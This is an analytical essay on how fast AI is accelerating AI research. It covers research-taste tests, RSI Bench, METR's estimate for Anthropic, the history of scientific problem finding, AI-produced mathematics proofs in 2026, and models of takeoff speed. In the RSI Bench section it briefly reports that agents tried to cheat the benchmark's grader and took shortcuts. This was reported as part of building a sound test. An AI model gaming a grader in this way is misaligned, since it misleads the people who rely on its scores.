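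A project from April 2026 gave Claude agents more freedom by letting them come up with their own hypotheses and experiments. Their task was to find a way for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent, a method that reached 70 percent would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

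However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had also chosen the question and written the scoring rules. Few open questions in AI research have a known floor, a known ceiling and an automatic score, so somebody had to notice that this one could be put in that form.

Anthropic reports that its staff, working with these models, now produce far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than the company has the capacity to pursue. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher told METR people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. But a long list of possible experiments is useful only if a laboratory can tell which ones are worth its computing power.

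### Measuring research taste

Researchers call the skill of choosing questions "taste". In interviews at Anthropic, engineers said they tended to give AI the tasks whose results they could easily check, and to keep most of the tasks that involved design or taste. They also said this boundary was moving as the models improved.

Anthropic has tried to measure taste directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour that wasted effort. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 percent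 of the time.

Beating a choice already known to be bad isn't hard, so the absolute scores mean little by themselves. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and the 20 percent figure applied to Mythos Preview, over two thirds of all moments would have to be detours for the model to give better advice than the researcher more than half the time, and most researchers presumably take fewer detours than that.

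The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because all the models were tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so some of the rise could be due to chance. The judge may also favor suggestions that resemble its own. The models only proposed a next step, so the test can't show what would have happened if someone had followed it.

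The test also covers only a narrow kind of research taste. In the sessions, someone had already decided that a problem was worth investigating, such as why a training run kept crashing. Deciding what a team should work on for the next three months is a different judgment, and a laboratory may not know for a year whether it chose well.

### Forty-five problems that people posed

Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, released a broader test in December 2026. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and building better evaluators. An agent starts with code, data and a method that already works, and has up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, to improve on it. A hidden test then determines the score:

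share of the gap closed = (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

On one task, the baseline method solves 11 percent of the problems. An agent that solves 74 percent has gained 63 of the 89 possible points, or 71 percent of the gap. An agent that solves fewer problems than the baseline gets a negative score.

GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7 percent of the gap on average over three attempts at each task, the most of the 13 models. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. But no model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pre-training, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived, although they note that GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed only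 24.9 percent.

The low pre-training score is hard to interpret. The top of the scale is a theoretical best, such as zero prediction error, rather than what a good researcher could achieve in the same 12 hours. No model can predict ordinary text without error, so on a task scored that way even an excellent result would close only part of the gap. Twelve hours on one chip is also very little for pre-training research, where the benefits of many ideas are visible only in large runs.

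RSI Bench mostly tests problem solving, because every task comes with a goal, a baseline and a score. The agent still decides which experiments to run, and Yi and Gosai list "testing the wrong ideas" among the common failures, along with stopping early and taking shortcuts. But about 60 human researchers made the larger choices. They and others submitted hundreds of proposals, of which 45 have been accepted so far. Each proposal had to leave room for improvement and fit a realistic budget. Agents then tried to cheat the grader, other agents attempted the task honestly, and two people checked that it was well specified. Most proposals hadn't become usable problems by the release, even though experts had set out to write them, but more are still in review.

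### METR's assessment of Anthropic

RSI Bench tests agents working alone, whereas METR studied how quickly a whole company of people and models was progressing. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

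Part of the evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyzes it:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
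| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa points out that the interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's older models may have scored lower than they should have, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

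METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's two estimates together imply AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

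Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at the supply of training problems.

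### Are problems scarce now?

If a shortage of problems had been holding Anthropic back, extra AI labor shouldn't have helped much. In the first section's toy laboratory, where problems were scarce, even unlimited effort would raise progress only from 0.9 to 1 unit a year. Under the same rule, extra effort alone can double progress only if effort was initially the smaller of the two inputs. Davidson (2026) makes a similar argument about computing power for experiments in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks a doubling driven by labor rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, but not the more plausible claim that one will appear later.

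So METR's estimate counts against the view that problems are already the main limit, at least for tasks that people can specify clearly. But it doesn't rule that view out, because AI labor can produce problems as well as solve them. Models already help to build training environments, and some of the doubling may have come from a larger supply of training problems. In that case, problems may have been scarce until AI supplied more of them. The public evidence doesn't show whether this happened.

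The index also measures little of the work that is hard to specify, because it consists largely of tasks with clear answers. Those are the tasks for which developers can most easily make more training exercises. A company could double its pace on them while making no progress at choosing research directions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even well-specified abilities are becoming harder to measure.

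Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October 2026. The gap between that figure and a twofold speedup in overall progress could arise even if experiments were well chosen, because experiments still have to wait for computing power and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cotra (2026) uses a simple growth calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimates that doubling overall progress might take a tenfold speedup of labor even if judgment did not decline.

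### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert expects the gains to be real but not to compound into an explosion. An explosion, he argues, would require models to keep improving their successors, each round to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop to run without losing efficiency. He instead expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building models, but friction weakens all three conditions, and adding more agents and computing power brings more repetition. In hindsight, progress would look closer to linear than exponential.

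Lambert's first source of friction is that the research agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can work all night to lower one number, such as a model's prediction error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't guarantee that users will find the model more productive. Developers have to improve many measures at once, and the best researchers are good at making many separate ideas work together. In post-training, Lambert says more than 90 percent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other things. He expects models' research ability to level off because there are too many things to try and too many possible goals.

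Lambert wrote this in March 2026, before METR's assessment. A doubled pace is faster than heavy friction would suggest, but one year of data can't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising. The RSI Bench results fit his argument in one respect, since agents make limited progress even with a single score to raise. The benchmark doesn't test balancing many goals, which he considers the harder part.

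Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by contrast, expects models to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He bases this on AI's progress in fields with checkable answers, so much depends on how closely AI research resembles those fields. Anthropic thinks models may lack taste only for a while, as they once lacked the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Lambert instead draws a comparison with writing, where he thinks models have mostly stopped improving because people's preferences conflict.

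Anthropic also argues that AI research could speed up a great deal without AI taste. Most progress, it says, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and people can steer far more of this work when models carry it out. A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how far this could go. If people still do a share h of the work at the old speed and AI does the rest s times faster, then

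overall speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose people choose the research directions and AI does the rest of the work 20 times faster than people did. If choosing directions was 5 percent of the work, research overall goes about 10 times faster. If it was 20 percent, research goes about 4 times faster, and it could not go more than 5 times faster however fast the AI became.

The formula assumes that choosing takes no longer when there is more to choose from. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to review. People who receive 20 times as many results might likewise need more time to read them, or might choose with less thought. A bad choice wastes the computing power used in the experiments that follow from it, as well as the time spent choosing.

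Developers could try to train research taste as they train coding. Each exercise would show a model the state of a project, ask for the next step and reward a good choice. Anthropic's 129 detours are almost such exercises, and its agents produce more records of research every day. But a record shows only how the chosen step turned out. To score a different step reliably, someone has to carry it out. Testing an explanation for why a program crashed may take minutes, but testing an idea for how to train the next large model could take another full training run.

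## What the history of science shows about finding and solving problems

Scientists have been choosing questions for centuries, so their record is a much longer test than any AI company's of whether problems or the effort to solve them runs short. People have interpreted that record in three ways. Some think that posing a good problem is rarer than solving one. Others think that questions multiply on their own and the labor of answering them runs short. Still others think that the questions anyone can ask depend on instruments and earlier knowledge.

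### Posing the problem

Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938) that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution", because solving it may take only mathematical or experimental skill. They had just described how Galileo posed the problem of measuring the speed of light but failed to solve it. In his test, two people stood far apart at night with covered lanterns. One uncovered his lantern, the other uncovered his when he saw the light, and the first judged the delay. Light travels a mile and back in about 11 millionths of a second, so they could detect only their own reaction times.

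The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to measure this skill, which they called problem finding, and reported the results in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They gave 31 art students in Chicago a table with 27 objects on it. Each student chose some objects, arranged them on a second table and drew them. The researchers recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely he explored them and how unusual his choices were. Artists then rated the drawings. The problem-finding score correlated at 0.54 with the ratings for originality, 0.40 with those for overall value and 0.28 with those for craftsmanship. It also correlated at roughly 0.3 with the former students' success as artists about seven years later.

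With only 31 people, a correlation of 0.3 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The originality result is firmer, but a drawing of unusual objects may look original regardless of how the artist chose them. The study also didn't vary how much time or training the students had, so it can't show that problem finding limited them more than skill or effort did.

David Hilbert made the best-known attempt to supply a whole field with problems. He presented ten unsolved problems in mathematics at a congress in Paris in 1900, and the printed version of his lecture had 23. He wanted a problem to be clear, and difficult enough to attract mathematicians without being out of reach. This is close to the requirement that a training exercise have a pass rate between zero and one.

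Hilbert's tenth problem shows how a list of problems can steer research. Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. To prove that no such procedure exists, mathematicians first needed an exact definition of a procedure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing provided one in 1936 while answering another of Hilbert's questions, and it became a foundation of computer science. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, building on two decades of work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

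Some of these problems came from earlier mathematicians. The Riemann hypothesis, part of Hilbert's eighth problem, dates from 1859. Hilbert's contribution was mostly to select the problems, which gave them prestige. We can't know how mathematics would have developed over the century without his list, and a lot of important work happened outside it. Topology, for example, barely appears on it.

### More questions than anyone can answer

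The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that science can't run out of questions, because each answer makes new ones possible. For example, nobody could ask how the two strands of DNA separate when a cell divides until James Watson and Francis Crick showed in 1953 that DNA has two intertwined strands. Auffinger (2026) notes in *Open problems, open mathematics* that knot theory, a branch of mathematics, later unexpectedly helped explain how enzymes untangle DNA.

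Rescher expected science to run short of effort rather than questions. Scientists make the easy observations first, so he thought a steady flow of major discoveries would require exponentially growing resources. But his argument concerns the number of questions and doesn't show that new ones are as fruitful as old ones.

The economist Martin Weitzman modeled the idea mathematically in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, new ideas come from combining existing ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. A set of n ideas has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so four ideas make six pairs. If every pair produces a new idea, there are then ten ideas and 45 pairs, 39 of them untried. If those 39 also produce new ideas, there are 49 ideas and 1,176 pairs.

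Researchers can't try pairs that fast. Suppose they start with ten ideas and can try 20 pairs a year, and that one pair in five works.

| Year | Ideas | Possible pairs | Pairs tried so far | Pairs still untried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 14 | 91 | 20 | 71 |
| 2 | 18 | 153 | 40 | 113 |
| 3 | 22 | 231 | 60 | 171 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,225 | 200 | 1,025 |

The researchers gain four ideas a year no matter how long the backlog gets. If they could try 40 pairs a year, they would gain eight. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth may be people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

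But a pair of ideas isn't yet a problem, because it has no goal and no way to check a solution. The example also assumes that researchers pick pairs blindly. If they could recognize pairs with a two-in-five chance of working, they would gain eight ideas a year with no extra effort. Researchers could therefore have a backlog of a thousand combinations and still be severely short of good problems.

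### Several people with the same answer

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed natural selection. It seems that more than one person can solve a problem once the conditions are right.

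The historian Derek de Solla Price offered a simpler explanation of simultaneous discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose 1,000 blindfolded men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples are reached for by no one, another 368 by exactly one man, and 264 by two or more. If the apples are possible discoveries, chance alone produces many simultaneous discoveries and leaves over a third of the possible ones unmade. On this account, a long list of simultaneous discoveries shows that many people were pursuing the same set of possible discoveries, but it doesn't show that any particular discovery was inevitable.

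Darwin and Wallace independently asked how species originate and independently arrived at natural selection as the answer. Both had traveled widely, seen how species vary from place to place, and read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food. Since this similar experience could lead two people to the same question, the experience may have been what was scarce, rather than problems ready to be solved.

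### What instruments make it possible to ask

The later history of Galileo's question fits this view. In 1676, Ole Rømer found the first good evidence that light has a finite speed. He used timings of the eclipses of Io, a moon of Jupiter, rather than a better version of Galileo's lantern experiment. Astronomers had been recording these timings partly to help work out longitude. The eclipses came late when the Earth was far from Jupiter, and Rømer realized that this was because the light had farther to travel. Galileo had helped make this possible when he discovered Io in 1610, with a telescope he was using for other purposes.

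Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to other scientists, says that technology largely drives biology, with whole fields emerging and dying within years. He mentions CRISPR, which edits genes, RNA-seq, which measures which genes are active, and cryo-EM, which produces images of frozen molecules. Each let biologists observe or manipulate things they couldn't before. Without these tools, twice as many clever biologists could have proposed questions about single molecules, but they couldn't have checked the answers.

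Theories, like instruments, can supply problems. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn called most research "normal science", meaning work within a framework that a field accepts. The framework supplies puzzles and gives scientists reason to believe each has a solution. In the 1840s, for instance, Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. Urbain Le Verrier assumed Newton's theory was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the discrepancy. Astronomers soon found Neptune close to that position.

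Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers searched for another hidden planet for decades, until Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity that required no such planet. Solving skill had been the limit for Uranus, but more searching could not explain Mercury's orbit until somebody changed the question. Astronomers could not have known this in advance because the two problems looked the same.

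### Falling research productivity

As knowledge accumulates, each new scientist has more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 study of American patents, he found that inventors' age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade and average team size by about 17 percent per decade. Inventors were also becoming more specialized. This burden slows problem solving, and it probably makes problems harder to pose too, since a good question may require knowledge spread over several people.

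Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured the overall effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

where the number of researchers is research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, or 35 percent a year, from the early 1970s to the 2010s. But it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that rate at the end as at the beginning. Productivity therefore fell to one eighteenth of its original level, a decline of nearly 7 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found declines in crop yields and medicine as well, and in the American economy as a whole.

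A shortage of either input could explain this fall. Under the first section's rule, 1/progress = 1/problems + 1/effort, progress is 1 unit a year when problems and effort are both 2. If effort then rises eighteenfold to 36 but progress stays at 1, the supply of good problems may have fallen from 2 to about 1.03. Or the supply may have stayed at 2 while each problem came to need 18 times as much work, so that 36 units of effort accomplish only what 2 did before. The figures for growth and researchers are the same in both cases, but doubling effort again would raise progress by about 1 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second.

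For chips, the second explanation seems more likely. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps that listed what it needed for future generations of chips and marked the obstacles nobody yet knew how to overcome. The engineers had plenty of well-defined problems, and those problems kept getting harder. Still, the measure counts only transistors, so it can't show whether some of those researchers would have achieved more by asking how to better use the transistors they had.

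### Mathematics in 2026

A cleaner test would multiply the effort suddenly while leaving the stock of questions unchanged. Something close to that happened in mathematics in 2026. In August, an early version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems with about $2,000 of computation in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that a model the company began training on August 28 had, by September 21, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

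On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to the model (TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, and the rest were general proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

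A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. A week earlier, forecasters had expected one around 2035, according to a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. But people posed all of these problems, including the hardest.

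By a simple count, progress was still limited by the ability to solve problems, since the October release contained nothing on about 91 percent of the 4,000 problems. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, also says that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computation, and that there is no upper limit to how hard a problem can be.

The count looks different within some fields, and a problem that remains open in number theory is little help to a specialist in percolation. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first responses, including that of Xiaolei Wu, who recognized in the release almost all the major open problems in his area of group theory. Calegari (2026) recounts in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, found that the release covered every major open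 problem he had ever mentioned in public.

### Are good questions running out?

Tao (2026), another Fields medalist, had warned in September that people were using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He compares mathematics to a country that is surrounded by an ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can produce unlimited bad problems, such as asking for some very distant digit of pi, but these are unlikely to lead to insights or connect with anything else.

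AI has also made good problems harder to recognize, Tao (2026) wrote the same day. Mathematicians used to judge a problem partly by how its difficulty compared with that of similar problems. In areas where AI now solves so much, he says, those differences have disappeared, and no clear boundary separates what AI can solve from what it can't. He calls identifying a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource". Information about AI's failures would help to locate the boundary, but AI companies have published little of it. A list of the 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no publishable progress might be almost as useful to mathematicians as some of the proofs.

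Auffinger also worries that AI gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising directions. Even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can attract enough AI effort to solve it before the original project is finished. Some of his colleagues have already stopped posting drafts online, and he now advises his students to be careful about what they share. Secrecy could make good problems scarcer for each mathematician even if the total number stayed the same.

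In September, 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes solving problems as a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The proxy worked because a mathematician who solved a famous problem usually had to develop new ideas that others could use. The signatories fear that mass-produced true-or-false answers could ruin fertile areas of research without adding such ideas.

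The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a problem can be solved well before people understand the solution. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, so Alpöge released only the Lean code. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide for human readers with AI models, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the draft still assumes 13 hypotheses without proving them. If mathematicians find new questions by understanding proofs, it may take years for them to find the questions this proof raises.

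Calegari thinks his colleagues are too gloomy. He sees a field's central problems as the natural limits of current understanding, and solving them as a first step beyond those limits. He thinks even solving every problem in the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures about numbers, wouldn't finish number theory, any more than the periodic table finished chemistry. He hopes AI will free mathematicians from working on the first natural conjecture they can't prove, and let them pursue the deeper reasons behind it.

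Calegari's historical example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a program to classify them in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, although one case took another two decades. Good questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists. But Calegari admits that much of the interest in the subject faded once the famous problem was solved. The example supports both sides, because the field still had questions but had lost the goal that had helped people choose which ones to work on.

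Henry Wilton similarly writes in Proofs and Prompts that open problems are a resource mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that the community gave them their value. A model could write 4,000 new conjectures in an afternoon, but finding out which of them deserved the attention that Hilbert's problems received would take much longer.

There are early signs that answers do lead to more answers. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where there would be none if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Four other papers in the release cited the proof, and Leech and colleagues have already identified an outside follow-up. The release also settled a version of Hilbert's tenth problem about solutions in fractions instead of whole numbers. That question had remained open for more than half a century after Matiyasevich's proof,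 and the solution used two other new results from the release. Roman Sauer found that a construction from his work appeared in solutions to two problems that he considers extremely far apart. This is the kind of recombination Weitzman described, but here AI combined ideas to solve problems rather than to pose them.

The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences predicts that human expertise will remain crucial for identifying promising questions (quoted in Tao, 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*). Mathematicians have an interest in this being true. The events of 2026 don't test the prediction, because OpenAI and Alpöge mainly used their models to answer existing questions.

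### AI and the range of topics

Some evidence from other sciences suggests that AI narrows the range of questions researchers study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyzes 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI gained professionally, but the use of AI was associated with a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics and 22 percent less engagement among scientists with one another's work. The paper attributes this to AI drawing research toward areas with the most data, so that it automates established fields instead of opening new ones.

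A loss of less than 5 percent is small, and fields with abundant data may have attracted scientists for other reasons too. The data also come from a period when most scientific AI did narrow tasks such as classifying images, so the finding may not apply to models that can propose hypotheses. Still, the result shows how optimization power can affect problem supply. If one kind of question becomes much easier to answer, researchers have less reason to look for others, even when each of them chooses sensibly.

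### From human science to AI

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Tao lists three reasons: people agree on whether a proof is correct, proofs need no physical experiments, and a huge amount of good mathematical writing is available digitally. In fields without these features, more solving power may produce answers that nobody can check. AI research has some of these features, since its experiments run on computers and many produce a score, but a large training run is closer to a physical experiment than to a proof.

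Jones's burden of knowledge should slow AI less than it slows people. Each human scientist has to spend years learning what earlier ones knew, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it thousands of times. A single model can also know several fields well enough to notice a connection that no human specialist would see. But copies are less independent than people. In Price's example, 1,000 men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples find about 632 different apples. If 1,000 copies of a model tend to try the same ideas, they will make fewer distinct discoveries than 1,000 independent searchers, and adding copies will mostly produce duplicates.

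Open problems also run out differently from training exercises, which a developer can reuse with another model. Once someone proves a conjecture, it is no longer an open problem for anyone, though the theorem may raise new questions. The shortage Tao describes is therefore mainly evidence about research questions, such as those discussed under research taste in the previous section.

AI research differs from pure mathematics because it has an external goal, which is to make models more useful. Once a famous problem is solved, mathematicians have to agree on what is worth doing next, whereas AI developers can still ask what else would improve their models, much as chip engineers could always ask how to fit in more transistors. The goal doesn't determine which experiment to run, but developers can use it to judge their choice afterward.

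Computing power also plays part of the role in AI research that telescopes played in astronomy. Some behavior appears only in large models, so researchers without enough hardware can't observe it or test explanations for it. A bigger cluster therefore lets researchers ask new questions as well as work faster on old ones.

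## What problem supply implies for takeoff speed

How quickly AI takes off depends on how much extra progress comes from extra AI labor. In November 2026, Cotra used METR's finding that the pace of progress had doubled at Anthropic to estimate how much labor the doubling had required. Models become more capable because developers train them on more hardware and because better algorithms use that hardware more efficiently. Hardware wasn't growing faster than before, so algorithms had to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra estimates that they improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

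Better algorithms take labor, to come up with ideas and write the code, and computing power, to test the ideas in experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

research output = labor^(1/2) × computing power^(1/2)

With ten times the labor and the same computing power, output rises by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Doubling output takes four times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs about ten times the labor to keep up its pace, close to the 12 times that its staff reported. She compares ten times the labor to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

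The exponents don't have to be equal. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing power. In that version, ten times the labor gives about 3.5 times the output.

### A third input

Neither version includes problems. Suppose they are a third input and all three have equal shares:

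research output = labor^(1/3) × computing power^(1/3) × problems^(1/3)

"Problems" here means both training exercises and research questions. With problems included as a third input, a tenfold increase in labor raises output only 2.15-fold if nothing else changes, but 4.64-fold if the supply of problems also rises tenfold. Extra labor can therefore look less or more valuable than in Cotra's calculation, depending on how much the supply of problems grows. If it grows 3.2-fold while labor grows tenfold, output grows 3.2-fold, the same as in her calculation.

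These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured what share problems should have. AI companies' modest spending on environments suggests that it is well below a third. If it were 5 percent, with labor and computing power splitting the rest equally, ten times the labor would give 3.0 times the output. Having ten times the problems as well would raise that to only about 3.3 times.

A small share can be misleading, though. When inputs multiply, enough of one can always make up for a shortage of another. A laboratory with no suitable exercises for its newest model may not be able to fix that with more engineers or chips. The first section's rule covers this case. For three inputs it can be written as a harmonic mean:

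research output = 3 / (1/labor + 1/computing power + 1/problems)

Each input starts at 1, so output starts at 1 too.

| Change | Output if inputs multiply | Output with the harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labor | 2.15 | 1.43 |
| Unlimited labor | Unlimited | 1.5 |
| Ten times the labor and problems | 4.64 | 2.5 |
| Ten times all three | 10 | 10 |

Under the harmonic mean, more labor alone could not have doubled the rate at which Anthropic's algorithms improve, but quadrupling both labor and problems could have. More computing power for experiments would also have helped, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy it once its researchers were working faster. He estimates that accounting for this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half.

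The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 when inputs multiply and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates it for labor and computing power from 27 yearly observations of four AI developers. If computing power is measured as the raw amount, the estimate is 2.58, so each input can easily replace the other. If it is measured as the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate is about zero, so extra labor is useless without more experiments. The data are rough. For example, the paper assumes that every developer used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

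### When better AI brings more problems

So far we have taken the tenfold rise in labor as given. In recursive self-improvement, the AI itself provides the extra labor, and it may also add to the supply of problems.

Let A be the AI's ability, on a scale where doubling A doubles the research labor it can do on the same chips. How fast A rises depends on labor, problems and how hard further improvement has become:

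dA/dt = k × A^(1 − b) × labor^a × problems^c

The left side is the speed of improvement. The symbols on the right are:

- k is a constant that includes computing power, which stays fixed in this example.
- b measures diminishing returns. If b is zero, the same research effort keeps producing the same percentage improvement. The larger b is, the more effort each further percent takes.
- a and c are the shares of labor and problems, as in the equations above.

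Labor is proportional to A. Let the supply of problems be proportional to A^f, where f shows how strongly it responds to ability. If f is zero, better AI brings no more problems. If f is 0.5, doubling ability brings 41 percent more problems, and if f is 1, it brings twice as many. Substituting these gives

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − b) × A^a × A^(c × f) = k × A^m

m = 1 − b + a + c × f

where k has absorbed the starting amounts of labor and problems. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(m − 1). If m is below 1, the growth rate falls as the AI gets better. If m is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if m is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster.

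If a and c are 1/3 and b is 0.5, then m is 0.83 when f is 0 and 1.17 when f is 1. m passes 1 at f = 0.5, so growth speeds up only if the supply of problems rises faster than the square root of ability. The next table shows what this means if the first doubling of ability takes 12 months in every case.

| f | m | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 13.5 months | 34 months | 17.8 years |
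| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.17 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

Ability rises about a thousandfold over ten doublings in every row, so growth can slow and still bring very large gains. In the last row, ability becomes infinite after about nine years under the formula, so the formula must stop applying before then.

The result is sensitive to b. With these shares, growth accelerates if b is below 1/3, even if better AI brings no new problems (f = 0). If b is above 2/3, growth slows even if the supply of problems keeps pace with ability (f = 1). Between those values, whether growth accelerates depends on f.

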